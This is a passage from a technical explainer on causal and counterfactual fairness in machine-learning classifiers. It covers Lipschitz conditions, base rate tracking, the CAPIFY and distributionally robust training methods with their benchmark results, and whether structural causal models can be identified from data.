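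In the admissions example, a causal metric does this if preparation has the same distribution in both groups. An applicant with A = 0 then has the same rank within their group as their twin has in the other, so matching by rank and matching by twins give the same pairs. The two methods give different pairs when preparation differs between the groups for reasons other than group membership. Matching by rank makes up for all 14 points of the gap, and the causal model for only 10. An institution that wants parity has to justify making up for the remaining four points by something other than the test's distortion.

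### What causally fair policies can cost

Equal rates do not guarantee that a policy benefits the disadvantaged group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies five causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, in a simulated college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score, and has a limited number of places. It wants students who will graduate and a diverse class, so the value of admitting an applicant is their chance of graduating plus a bonus of 1/4 if they belong to the disadvantaged group.

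Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy under each definition. In every case, another policy with no more places produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The policy that satisfied the definition was therefore strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that everyone whose preferences the analysis considers would choose the alternative. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

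The lottery follows from the uncertainty about each person's counterfactual:

1. Take the applicants whose record gives them the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of their possible counterfactual records.
2. None of those records can have a higher chance, so all of them must have the same one.
3. If changing race could turn any score into any other, those records include every score in the other group. Everyone in that group therefore has the highest chance.
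4. The remaining applicants must match an average over the other group, so they have it as well.

Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that this argument fails if changing race shifts every score by a fixed amount. This is true in the admissions example, where each record has a single twin and a college can use cutoffs ten points apart for the two groups. But they expect constant shifts to be rare in practice. Suppose the disadvantage lowers some applicants' scores by 5 points, others' by 15, and the rest by something in between, and the college cannot tell who lost how much. The argument then applies to each score and its neighbours in turn, until everyone must have the same chance of admission. The additive models behind causal metrics avoid this result by assuming that a record determines its twin exactly.

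Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that almost every population has the same problem of dominated policies, though for one of the five definitions, counterfactual predictive parity, they prove it only in some common cases. A typical small change to the population would remove any exceptions. The proof assumes that the value of admitting applicants varies continuously, and that all decision makers agree on who is worth admitting and on the ranking within each group, and differ only in how much they value diversity.

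Under these assumptions, an efficient policy admits everyone above a cutoff in each group and nobody below it. The Lipschitz condition forbids sharp cutoffs, so it makes admissions less efficient even where a causal metric avoids the lottery. Suppose preparation ranges evenly from 10 to 100, and the university admits each applicant with probability equal to their preparation divided by 100. It admits 55% of applicants, and the average preparation of those admitted is about 67. A cutoff that admits the same share would raise the average to about 75.

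Someone who thinks that twins deserve equal treatment for its own sake could accept this loss. The theorem does not cover this view, because it assumes that policies matter only for whom they admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather choose policies by their consequences, with diversity among the goals. They concede that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people want. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reuses their admissions model and finds that many efficient policies satisfy a different causal measure exactly. The problem therefore lies with particular definitions, not with causal reasoning in general.

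### Comparing groups by their base rates

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) proposes applying the Lipschitz idea to groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property being predicted, such as repaying a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Half of this requirement, that the difference in average scores be no larger than the difference in base rates, is a Lipschitz condition with groups in place of people.

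The advantage is that the distance between groups comes from a statistic. Eva argues that no comparable source exists for individuals. If a learning algorithm chooses the features that define similarity, somebody has to check that algorithm for fairness, and using the Lipschitz condition to do so would require another metric. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics.

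Eva concedes that base rate tracking misses the self-fulfilling prophecy, because swapping the risk scores of a qualified and an unqualified member of the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. Eva replies that other group measures, such as error rates, would detect the swaps if there were many. But these measures would not help a single qualified applicant whose score was swapped.

Neither the Lipschitz condition nor base rate tracking implies the other. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.5 chance of repaying, while half of the other group has a 0.1 chance and half has a 0.9 chance, so both base rates are 0.5. If the metric is the difference in chances, a score equal to the distance of each person's chance from 0.5 satisfies the Lipschitz condition. But the score averages 0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so it violates base rate tracking.

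The other half of Eva's requirement, that average scores differ at least as much as base rates, can conflict with a causal metric. Eva considers it manifestly unfair to predict similar reoffending rates for women and men if women reoffend much less. But if sex affects reoffending and the background variables are independent of sex, a causal metric that protects sex requires equal average scores. These scores overstate women's risk relative to men's. Eva's criterion has a different problem, because it requires scores to reproduce a difference in base rates even when discrimination produced it. Eva answers that an accurate risk score can be fair even if the resulting decisions should favour the disadvantaged group.

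### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Researchers often present individual and group fairness as competing goals. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* describes them as often mathematically incompatible, because equalizing rates may require different thresholds for groups whose members have similar features. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the real conflict is between assumptions about why groups differ.

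If a college attributes a difference in SAT scores to applicants' own choices, it can compare individuals by their raw scores and use a group measure that accepts different admission rates, such as equal calibration, which requires a given risk score to be equally accurate in each group. If it attributes the difference to unjust disadvantage, it can require statistical parity or adjust the metric. For example, if disadvantage lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points, the adjusted metric treats a 1500 in that group as similar to a 1600 in the other. Raw scores conflict with statistical parity because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the cause of the difference, and adjusted scores conflict with equal calibration for the same reason.

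The earthmover theorem supports Binns on this point. Under the score distance, a university that favours higher scores will accept the groups at different rates, whereas under the preparation distance, one that favours better-prepared applicants automatically satisfies parity. An applicant with A = 0 who loses a place to someone with the same score can still object, but only on the grounds that the test did not lower the other applicant's score by ten points.

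But agreement on principles does not remove every conflict. In Binns's two cases, the whole difference between groups comes from either choice or injustice. If instead 10 of the 14 points come from the test and the other 4 from a confounded difference in preparation, using raw scores corrects too little and enforcing parity may correct too much. The causal metric removes only the 10 points.

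## Training classifiers with a causal metric, and what the tests show

### The worst loss within a small causal distance

A causal metric determines which classifiers are fair, but a lender or university still needs a way to find an accurate one. Ehyaei and colleagues do this by changing what the learning algorithm minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the recorded cases. Their version minimizes the average, over training cases, of

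max ℓ(h(w), y), taken over all records w with d(v, w) ≤ Δ.

Here v is a person's record, y is the person's actual outcome, h is the classifier, ℓ is the loss, d is the causal metric and Δ is a small radius. As in SenSR, an adversary in effect chooses the record on which the classifier does worst, but here it chooses from all records within causal distance Δ of v, including the records of the person's twins.

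For example, suppose a university predicts whether applicants will graduate, and P does graduate. The loss is −ln of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. If the classifier predicts a probability of X/100, it gives P 0.70, and the loss is 0.36. But P's twin scored 60, and an applicant from the twin's group who scored 58 is two points of preparation away from P. With a radius of two points, the worst loss is −ln 0.58 = 0.54. If the classifier instead predicts preparation divided by 100, the lowest probability within that radius is 0.68, and the worst loss is 0.39.

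If P does not graduate, the worst loss comes from the record with the highest predicted probability, which is 0.72 for both classifiers, so neither has an advantage. In general, a gap between twins can raise the worst loss but never lower it. Giving both twins the lower of their two probabilities would leave the worst loss unchanged for people who graduate and reduce it for people who do not.

### How CAPIFY splits the objective

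Finding the worst record for every training case is difficult, and Ehyaei and colleagues report that training directly on this objective gave poor accuracy. Their alternative, CAPIFY, replaces the search with a penalty. The ball around a person is made up of smaller balls around each twin, so one can find the worst loss by choosing a twin and then a small change to that twin's background variables.

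For a small change, the loss rises by at most its slope times the size of the change, plus an error because the loss does not follow a straight line. CAPIFY adds these pieces to the ordinary loss as

μ₁ · (loss on the worst twin) + μ₂ · γ + μ₃ · (slope of the loss),

where γ is the largest straight-line error within the radius, and the three weights μ determine how much each term counts. The first term discourages different treatment of twins. The other two discourage sudden changes in treatment between people with nearly the same background variables.

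CAPIFY simplifies the original objective by measuring the slope and the error only around the person's own record, rather than around each twin. It also keeps the ordinary loss as a separate term. That term can reward a gap between twins' predictions when the protected attribute helps predict the outcome, but the worst-case loss never does.

### The distributionally robust version

CAPIFY gives the imaginary adversary the same radius for every person. A later method, which Ehyaei and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, limits the average distance instead, as SenSR does. With 100 applicants and an average of two points, the adversary could move everybody by two points or move ten applicants by twenty points each. Training then minimizes the highest loss on any population whose earthmover distance from the training data is at most δ. This approach is called distributionally robust optimization,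 and the causal version is called CDRO. Changing someone's protected attribute, along with everything it affects, adds nothing to the distance.

If the causal model and the classifier's score are both linear, no search is necessary. For several common loss functions, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the worst average loss equals

(average loss on the worst twin) + δ · L · ‖s‖\*.

L is the steepest slope of the loss function, and s lists how much the classifier's score changes when each non-protected background variable rises by one unit. The quantity ‖s‖\* is the most the score can change per unit of causal distance. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that two different records are never at distance zero. Twins violate that assumption, so the result needed a new proof.

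In the admissions example, a linear score has the form aA + bX. Substituting X = U − 10A gives

(a − 10b)A + bU.

The penalty is δ · L · |b|, which depends only on the response to preparation. The response to group membership, a − 10b, affects only the worst-twin loss. This response is zero when a = 10b, as in the score X + 10A.

The penalty also differs from ordinary regularization, which discourages large weights on the recorded variables. In the model of gender, education and income, one extra unit of talent for education raises education by 1 and income by 2, so a classifier that gives education and income a weight of 1 each responds three times as strongly to talent for education as to talent for income. Unlike ordinary regularization, which treats the two weights alike, the causal penalty accounts for this difference.

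For nonlinear models, there is an approximation with the same two parts: the loss on the worst twin, and δ times a measure of how steeply the loss changes around the twins. The error is of order δ², so halving δ cuts the error to about a quarter.

Ehyaei and colleagues also analyze training with an estimated metric. They bound how far the resulting classifier's worst-case loss can exceed the lowest possible, and the bound shrinks as the sample grows. If the metric's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, halving the bound can take 16 times as much data. The theorem assumes that the estimated metric approaches the true one. It bounds loss, so it does not directly limit how differently the classifier treats similar people.

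### Penalties and hard constraints

Dwork and colleagues' linear program excludes any classifier that violates the Lipschitz condition for even one pair of the people it covers. A penalty only increases the training loss for violations, so training can still produce a classifier that violates the condition if it is accurate enough to offset the penalty. The penalty also does not specify how large a gap in treatment a given distance permits. A larger μ₃ or δ makes the classifier respond less sharply to background variables, but no particular value corresponds to a rule such as "at most 0.01 per point".

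Ehyaei and colleagues concede that they have no theoretical guarantee that a classifier trained with CAPIFY will be individually fair. The robust method produces a hard constraint only when the protected attribute can take arbitrarily large values. The adversary can then change the attribute without limit, because the metric counts such changes as zero distance, and the worst-case loss is infinite if the classifier responds to the attribute at all. The classifier must therefore ignore it completely, which in the admissions formula means a = 10b. In practice, protected attributes have a limited range, so this case does not arise.

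### Measuring unfairness by area

Since the methods do not guarantee fairness, the researchers measure the remaining unfairness. They use the unfair area, which is the share of people for whom someone within a set radius, under the causal metric, gets a different decision. That other person can be any possible record, including one that isn't in the data. At radius zero, the unfair area includes only people whose twins get a different decision, so it measures violations of counterfactual fairness.

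Suppose the university admits everyone who scores at least 65. An applicant with A = 0 and preparation between 65 and 75 is admitted, but their twin scores below 65 and is rejected. The unfair area at radius zero therefore contains everyone in both groups with preparation between 65 and 75, which includes P and Q but not R. At a radius of two points, it extends from 63 to 77. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that with a linear causal model and a linear classifier, the unfair area is always a band like this one. Its width is an amount determined by how strongly the protected attribute affects the classifier's score, plus a margin proportional to the radius.

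They also describe a simple repair for an attribute with two values. Because twins form pairs, changing one of two conflicting decisions makes the treatment of both people fair. The university could admit the applicants with A = 1 who scored between 55 and 65, which is equivalent to a preparation cutoff of 65. It could instead reject the applicants with A = 0 who scored between 65 and 75, which raises that cutoff to 75. Either change removes all unfairness between twins, so the choice depends on whom the university wants to favour.

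The repair does not remove unfairness between people just above and just below the new cutoff. With a cutoff at 65, applicants with preparation between 63 and 67 are still in the unfair area at a radius of two points. Only giving everyone the same decision guarantees an unfair area of zero, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy. The measure is also a weaker test than the Lipschitz condition, since it is based on how many people are affected when yes/no decisions are compared at one distance.

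### CAPIFY's results

Ehyaei and colleagues tested CAPIFY on two real datasets. Adult contains United States census records and is commonly used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict reoffending. The researchers built structural causal models for both from causal graphs in earlier work by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser. They also used a partly artificial loan dataset and three fully artificial ones, whose equations they wrote. The table gives averages over 100 training runs, with the unfair area measured at a radius of 0.05. The real data are standardized, so for a change in a single variable this radius is a twentieth of a standard deviation.

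| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CAPIFY | Unfair area, ordinary training | Unfair area, CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Loan | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Artificial, independent variables | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Artificial, linear | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Artificial, nonlinear | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

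CAPIFY reduced the unfair area by about two thirds on both real datasets. Nearly all of the reduction came from treating twins alike. At radius zero, the unfair area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on Adult and from 0.17 to 0.01 on COMPAS. The share of people who would get a different decision after a small change that left their protected attribute alone rose from 0.04 to 0.05 on Adult and stayed at 0.04 on COMPAS. The terms for small changes therefore brought no visible benefit on the real data.

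Training directly on the worst-case objective helped much less. The unfair area was 0.23 on Adult, slightly worse than with ordinary training, and fell to 0.14 on COMPAS.

The dataset with independent variables serves as a check. The protected attribute affects nothing in it, so there is little to correct, and CAPIFY changes almost nothing. In the linear dataset, by contrast, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Its equations are

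X₁ = 2S + U₁ and X₂ = S − X₁ + U₂,

and the probability of a positive outcome depends on X₁ + X₂, which equals S + U₂. The protected attribute S therefore affects the outcome itself, as in Kusner and colleagues' university example, and a classifier that treats twins alike has to do without it.

CAPIFY failed in the nonlinear test, where its accuracy was 0.45 and its unfair area was 0.38. Always predicting the more common of the two outcomes would be right at least half the time and have an unfair area of zero. CAPIFY's predictions still contained some information about the true outcomes. Their Matthews correlation, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.25, down from 0.42 under ordinary training. All the penalty weights were 1, so the results do not show whether smaller weights would have given a better balance between accuracy and fairness.

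### The robust method's results

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the robust method on Adult, COMPAS and the linear artificial dataset, again with 100 runs and a radius of 0.05. This time the classifier was a logistic regression, and the causal models for the real data were linear.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CDRO | Unfair area, ordinary training | Unfair area, CDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
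| Adult | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Artificial, linear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

On COMPAS and the artificial data, the method removed most of the unfair area and lowered accuracy by two or three points. On Adult, it reduced the unfair area by one point and lowered accuracy by six points. The share of people vulnerable to small changes also rose there, from 0.03 to 0.04. The researchers think this probably happened because the linear causal model fits these data poorly.

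On Adult, the classifier from ordinary training has an unfair area of 0.21 in the first table and 0.05 in the second, although its accuracy is almost the same. The first experiment used a neural network and the second a logistic regression, and the causal models may also have differed, so the results do not show what caused the gap. An unfair area depends on both the classifier and the causal model, so it is not a general measure of how much unfairness a dataset produces.

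Both real-data experiments protect only sex, which also limits what their results show. In the COMPAS tests, race is an ordinary variable, so the metric can put two defendants of different races far apart even if they are otherwise identical. The unfair area on COMPAS therefore does not measure racial discrimination, which has been the main public concern about these data. In the linear model for Adult, sex affects education and working hours but not marital status. If marital status differs between the sexes in the data, a classifier can still rely on it without increasing the unfair area.

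### ECAPIFY and metrics learned from labelled pairs

CAPIFY and the robust method need the equations of a causal model. Ehyaei and colleagues developed ECAPIFY for cases where these are unknown. It learns the metric from pairs of people labelled near or far, much as EXPLORE learns from pairs labelled comparable or not. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, which stand for the non-protected background variables, and the learned distance compares these lists. Training reduces

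- d for a pair labelled near, and
- max(0, m − d) for a pair labelled far,

where d is the learned distance and m is a chosen margin. The first rule pulls near pairs together. The second pushes far pairs apart until they are at least m from each other. If m is 0.1, a far pair at distance 0.04 adds 0.06 to the loss, and a far pair at distance 0.3 adds nothing.

ECAPIFY then uses the learned metric to estimate each person's twins. It applies a penalty similar to CAPIFY's, but measures slopes in the recorded variables and checks them around every twin.

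The researchers assumed a causal model for each dataset, including Adult and COMPAS, and labelled pairs near or far according to that model's metric, so no person labelled any of the pairs. They trained the classifier without the model's equations, but the labels carried information from them. The experiment shows that a network can partly recover a causal metric from correct labels. It does not show whether human judges could provide such labels, which would require recognizing that a man and a woman with quite different records might be twins.

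Even with these labels, training did not fully recover the metric. At a radius of 0.1, the learned metric classified 82% of pairs correctly on Adult and 84% on COMPAS. Its distances were off by an average of 0.098 on both datasets, almost as much as the radius. This is understandable, because a near/far label shows only which side of a threshold a pair is on. Networks trained on exact distances did much better, classifying 95% of pairs correctly on Adult, but exact distances are the hardest information to obtain.

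Ehyaei and colleagues report that ECAPIFY reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY at a radius of 0.01, while keeping accuracy high. They say a key challenge is the lack of real datasets for learning causal metrics.

### How much the tests establish

All these results come from the researchers who developed the methods. The alternatives to ordinary training that they tested were designed mainly to make classifiers robust or to help people change unfavourable decisions, not to treat twins alike. The researchers left out an obvious comparison with an ordinary classifier trained only on each person's non-protected background variables, which they could have computed because they assumed additive noise models. Twins share these variables, so this classifier would have an unfair area of zero at radius zero, whereas CAPIFY left 0.03 on Adult, 0.22 on the loan data and 0.36 on the nonlinear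 data. CAPIFY might still be more accurate or handle small changes better, but the researchers did not test this.

A more basic limitation is that the same assumed causal model determines both the training penalty and the fairness score. This is reasonable on artificial data, where the researchers wrote the equations and know they are correct, so those tests show that the methods can work when the causal model is right. On Adult and COMPAS, a low unfair area shows that training achieved its objective, but nobody knows whether the twins in the model are the right ones.

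*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It compares the distribution of a classifier's predictions for people with the distribution for their counterfactuals, using a measure that is zero only when the two are identical. This measure is both a training penalty and a test score. Computing it on new people can reveal overfitting, but not errors in the causal model that generated the counterfactuals.

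Rerunning the CAPIFY experiments with the published code does not necessarily test the results afresh, because the benchmark script reuses the stored causal models and classifiers unless the user deletes them first.

Such a test can miss unfairness when the assumed causal model is wrong. In the admissions example, suppose the university believes the disadvantage is ten points, but it is really five. It admits everyone for whom X + 10A is at least 70. Under the assumed model, twins always get the same decision, so the unfair area at radius zero is zero. In reality, an applicant with A = 1 and a preparation of 67 scores 62 and gets in, while their true twin scores 67 and does not. The same happens to every pair of twins with preparation from 65 up to 70. Scoring the rule with a second causal model, in which the disadvantage is five points, would reveal the problem.

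## Whether the causal model can be known

A university that believes a group's disadvantage is ten points when it is really five could, in principle, discover its mistake. If it could assign applicants to groups at random (leaving aside whether anyone can vary a person's race), the difference between the groups' average scores would show the average effect. But a causal metric depends on each person's counterfactual twin, and two models can give the same person different twins even when no observation or experiment could distinguish the models.

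### Two models that fit the same data

Ehyaei and colleagues show this with two models, A and B, of three recorded variables. V₁ is the protected attribute. In both models,

V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁(1 − U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A third background variable, U₃, has a uniform distribution from 0 to N. The models differ only in how V₃ arises when V₁ and V₂ are equal:

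| Situation | V₃ in model A | V₃ in model B |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ and V₂ differ | V₂ if U₃ = 0, otherwise V₁ | V₂ if U₃ = 0, otherwise V₁ |
| V₁ and V₂ are equal | U₃ | N − U₃ |

Take a person with the record (1, 0, 0). The three steps for computing a counterfactual go as follows:

1. V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0, so U₂ must be 1. Since V₁ and V₂ differ and V₃ equals V₂, U₃ must be 0.
2. Set V₁ to 0.
3. V₂ is still 0, so V₁ and V₂ are now equal. V₃ becomes 0 in model A and N in model B.

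The person's twin is therefore (0, 0, 0) under model A and (0, 0, N) under model B. A causal metric has to put the person at distance zero from one of these records, and N can be as large as we like.

No data can show which model is right. U₃ and N − U₃ have the same distribution, so the two models predict the same distribution of V₃ for any values of V₁ and V₂, whether those values are observed or set by an experimenter. The models differ only in how a person's V₃ in one situation relates to the same person's V₃ in the other, and no one can be observed in both situations.

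The admissions example has the same problem. Suppose preparation ranges evenly from 10 to 100 in both groups. Under X = U − 10A, applicants with A = 1 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 90, and P, who scored 70, has a twin who scored 60. Now suppose instead that X = 100 − U for applicants with A = 1, so that whoever would do best in one group would do worst in the other. Their scores still range evenly from 0 to 90, but P's twin scored 30. The second model is absurd, but it fits the scores as well as the first does. In Silva's terms, the correlation ρ between a person's scores in the two worlds is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

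Ehyaei and colleagues generalize from their example to the proposition that, if the protected attribute affects any other variable, estimating a causal metric requires knowing the true structural equations, regardless of the amount or type of data. A causal graph is not enough because it shows only which variables affect which. Their fallback, ECAPIFY, learns from labelled pairs, but someone has to know which pairs are close to label them.

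The example supports the conclusion that data alone are not enough, which is somewhat weaker than the proposition. If one assumes that the equations have a certain form, one may be able to estimate the rest, as Ehyaei and colleagues do in their 2025 paper.

Kusner and colleagues conceded in 2017 that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distributions. They recommended testing whatever a model implies about observable data and treating the rest as conjecture. New data may still overturn a conjecture, for example if someone measures a previously hidden variable.

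### What added assumptions buy

Additive noise is the most common extra assumption. In the admissions example, it means that changing groups shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, which excludes the reversed model. If there are also no hidden common causes, an ordinary regression can recover the equations. The data then determine each person's twin, and only the metric's weights and scale still have to be chosen.

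The assumption of additive noise is partly testable, because it implies that the two groups' scores have the same distribution except for a shift. If scores in one group were 20% less spread out, the assumption would be false. A location-scale model, which lets a cause change the spread as well as the average, could still fit. But distributions of the same shape do not prove that noise is additive, since the reversed model also produces them.

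For race or sex, the additive-noise assumption often looks doubtful because discrimination rarely harms everyone equally. Suppose half the applicants with A = 1 lose 5 points and half lose 15, depending on which teachers they had. The average loss is still 10 points, so an additive model gives an applicant with A = 0 who scored 70 a twin who scored 60. The true twin scored either 65 or 55. If preparation has a standard deviation of 15 points, the uneven losses raise the standard deviation of scores only to 15.8, and a slightly smaller spread of preparation in that group would hide even that increase. Ehyaei and colleagues list additive noise among the limitations of their 2025 paper because it may not capture all real causal relationships.

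Assuming no hidden common causes means assuming that the background variables are independent. This can fail for race, because ancestry and family history influence both a person's race and the wealth and schools they grow up with. Sex is largely determined by chance at conception, so it shares fewer causes with other variables, though selection into the data can still make it correlate with them.

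Two other recorded variables can also share a cause. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from residents' neighbourhoods and arrest records. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and areas with more police have more recorded arrests. Socioeconomic conditions and policing practices influence both where people live and whether the police arrest them. A model that left out these shared causes would overestimate or underestimate the neighbourhood's effect on arrests.

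### Measuring the effect of hidden confounding

Since data usually cannot reveal a hidden common cause, one can instead ask how much harm it would do if it existed. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, did this with the law-school data. They represented a hidden cause as a correlation p between the background variables for grades and for the entrance test. Their procedure has four steps:

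1. Fit a causal model that assumes p = 0, and train a predictor on the background variables it gives.
2. Choose another value of p and refit the equations.
3. Use the refitted model to compute each student's twin.
4. Apply the original predictor to the student and the twin, and square the difference.

The average of these squares is the counterfactual unfairness. It would be zero if the first model were correct. An expert can then judge which values of p are plausible, or start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest p that produces it.

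Unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from 0, only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and faster again above 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise comes from a small misspecification of the model and the last from numerical instability. Negative correlations led to less unfairness than positive ones. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the United Kingdom, where they predicted employees' health from three measures of satisfaction, with race as the protected attribute. In that experiment, they allowed correlations among all three measures and searched for the worst combination within each limit.

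In both datasets, the fair predictor had lower unfairness at every level of confounding than an ordinary predictor, with or without race among its inputs. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because Kilbertus and colleagues measured unfairness differently for the two kinds of predictor. They used the gap between the outputs for a person and the person's twin for the fair predictor, but the gap from the fair predictor's output for the same person for the ordinary ones. An ordinary predictor can therefore score badly just because its output differs from the fair predictor's, and the figures do not show how much its output differs between twins.

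The study also varied a relatively harmless kind of confounding. Suppose membership of a group lowers grades by 1 point, each grade point adds 2 points to the test score, and parents' help, which is equally common in both groups, raises both. A regression that omits parents' help might estimate that each grade point adds 3 test points. It would then also wrongly estimate that group membership directly adds 1 point, because members with a given grade had more help on average than other students with that grade. The two errors cancel for a student's twin in the group, because the model predicts a change of −3 + 1 = −2 points, which is correct. Kilbertus and colleagues used more flexible equations and penalized large coefficients, so the errors may not cancel exactly in their results.

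The error from ignoring a hidden cause does not cancel when that cause also affects the protected attribute. In the earlier example, confounding accounts for 4 points of the 14-point gap, so a model that ignores it puts every pair of twins 14 points apart instead of 10. The experiments did not include this kind of confounding.

### Fairness under several rival models

If experts cannot agree on one causal model, a classifier might be required to be fair under all the candidates. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) explains why requiring exact fairness is too strict. Each model adds its own counterfactual twins, who must get the same prediction as the original person, and with enough models only a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction is fair under all of them. If the counterfactuals are uncertain, two models can be enough.

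Suppose the university considers two models, one with a disadvantage of five points and one with a disadvantage of ten. An applicant with A = 0 and a score of 70 must then have the same chance as applicants with A = 1 who scored 65 and 60. The same reasoning applies at every score, so applicants in the same group whose scores differ by five points must have the same chance. Adding a third model with a disadvantage of seven points would require the same chance for applicants whose scores differ by one point.

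Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε. A predictor f is approximately fair if

|f(person) − f(twin)| ≤ ε

under each model. Where a model gives a distribution of possible twins, this has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Admitting applicants with probability (X + 7.5A)/100 satisfies the condition for both five and ten points with ε = 0.025. P has a 0.70 chance, and P's twin has a chance of 0.725 under one model and 0.675 under the other.

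To train such a predictor, they add a penalty equal to λ times the amount by which gaps between twins exceed ε, summed over the models. They pick the smallest λ for which the condition holds for 95% of people under every model. They reject averaging the fair predictors for the different models, weighted by each model's probability, because the average could violate fairness badly under one model or even all of them, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

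They tested the method on the law-school data, using the two models behind Fair K and Fair Add, and on the COMPAS data, using two models that differ in some causal links. Prediction errors on the law-school data grew as ε shrank. On COMPAS, even with a small δ, the predictors were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased.

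The method's weakness is that it still needs a finite list of known candidate models. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, raised this objection and asked where the list would come from. If the true disadvantage were fifteen points and the list omitted it, P's twin would have a chance of 0.625, which differs from P's by three times the tolerance. The approach works best when experts disagree within a range they can specify, such as five to ten points.

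### Learning without the equations

Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, try to avoid equations altogether. A neural network turns each person's non-protected features into a list of numbers, Z. One predictor uses only Z, and another uses both Z and the protected attributes. Training adjusts Z so that it predicts the outcome well and so that adding the protected attributes improves the prediction as little as possible.

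This does not guarantee that twins get the same prediction. If race can be determined from Z, adding race gives the second predictor no advantage, so Z passes. Where discrimination affects the outcome itself, training even favors keeping race in Z, because race improves the predictions.

Duong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true counterfactuals, so they use other measures of fairness. For the law-school data, one of these is the Wasserstein (earthmover) distance. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table. All rows except the last two use linear regression.

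| Predictor of law-school grades | Error (RMSE) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.870 | 0.522 |
| Protected attributes left out | 0.889 | 0.097 |
| Counterfactually fair under one causal model | 0.906 | 0.019 |
| Counterfactually fair under another causal model | 0.914 | 0.070 |
| Method of Russell and colleagues | 0.917 | 0.030 |
| Method of Duong and colleagues | 0.900 | 0.009 |

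The new method looks best overall, but it is easy to score well on the fairness measure. When Duong and colleagues used decision trees instead of linear regression, a predictor that used all the variables, including race and sex, scored 0.010 on this measure. Its predictions were slightly less accurate than predicting the average grade for everyone.

For COMPAS, they used an index of how unevenly a classifier's errors fall on different people. The index is calculated only from predictions and actual outcomes, without the protected attribute or twins. A perfectly accurate classifier gets the best possible score, but Kusner and colleagues showed that such a classifier can be counterfactually unfair when the outcomes themselves reflect discrimination.

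Ehyaei and colleagues take another route in their 2025 paper, which is to train with an estimated metric. With N people in the sample, their bound on the excess worst-case loss is about

C₁/√N + C₂/N^η

with high probability. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on N. The first term comes from having a limited sample and the second from errors in the metric. The proof assumes an additive noise model, and it also assumes that the estimated distance between any two people differs from the true distance by at most a constant divided by N^η, for some positive η.

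The second assumption includes most of what is in doubt. A university that mistakes the 14-point gap for the effect of group membership will put P and Q four points apart instead of at distance zero. A larger sample will only make the university more certain of the wrong figure. The theorem shows that small errors in the metric do limited harm, but it gives no reason to expect small errors.

### Twins from optimal transport

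Optimal transport, the calculation behind the earthmover distance, can also compute twins directly from the two groups' distributions. It turns one distribution into the other with the least movement, and a person's twin is the record to which it moves them. When each person has a single score, this matches people by rank within their groups.

Optimal transport requires no causal graph or equations, but it assumes instead that twins are as close together as the data allow. In the admissions example with equal preparation, it gives P a twin who scored 60, which is correct if X = U − 10A. It would still give 60 if the reversed model were true, although P's real twin would then have scored 30. Like any matching by rank, it also removes the part of a gap that is due to confounding. With several features, somebody has to choose how to weight them when measuring movement, and this same choice makes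 a similarity metric difficult to specify.

Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, tested a related method on motor insurance. It predicts a premium for each customer, finds the premium at the same rank among customers of the other sex, and averages the two according to the groups' shares of the population. For example, suppose men and women are equally numerous, and a woman's predicted premium of 300 is higher than that of 60% of women. If the premium at the same rank among men is 360, she pays 330. The method did worse than leaving sex out of the model, by the study's measure of counterfactual fairness. Boonen and colleagues attribute this to adjusting premiums by rank within each group, which can give a man and a woman with similar risk profiles very different adjustments.

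### What applied work measures instead

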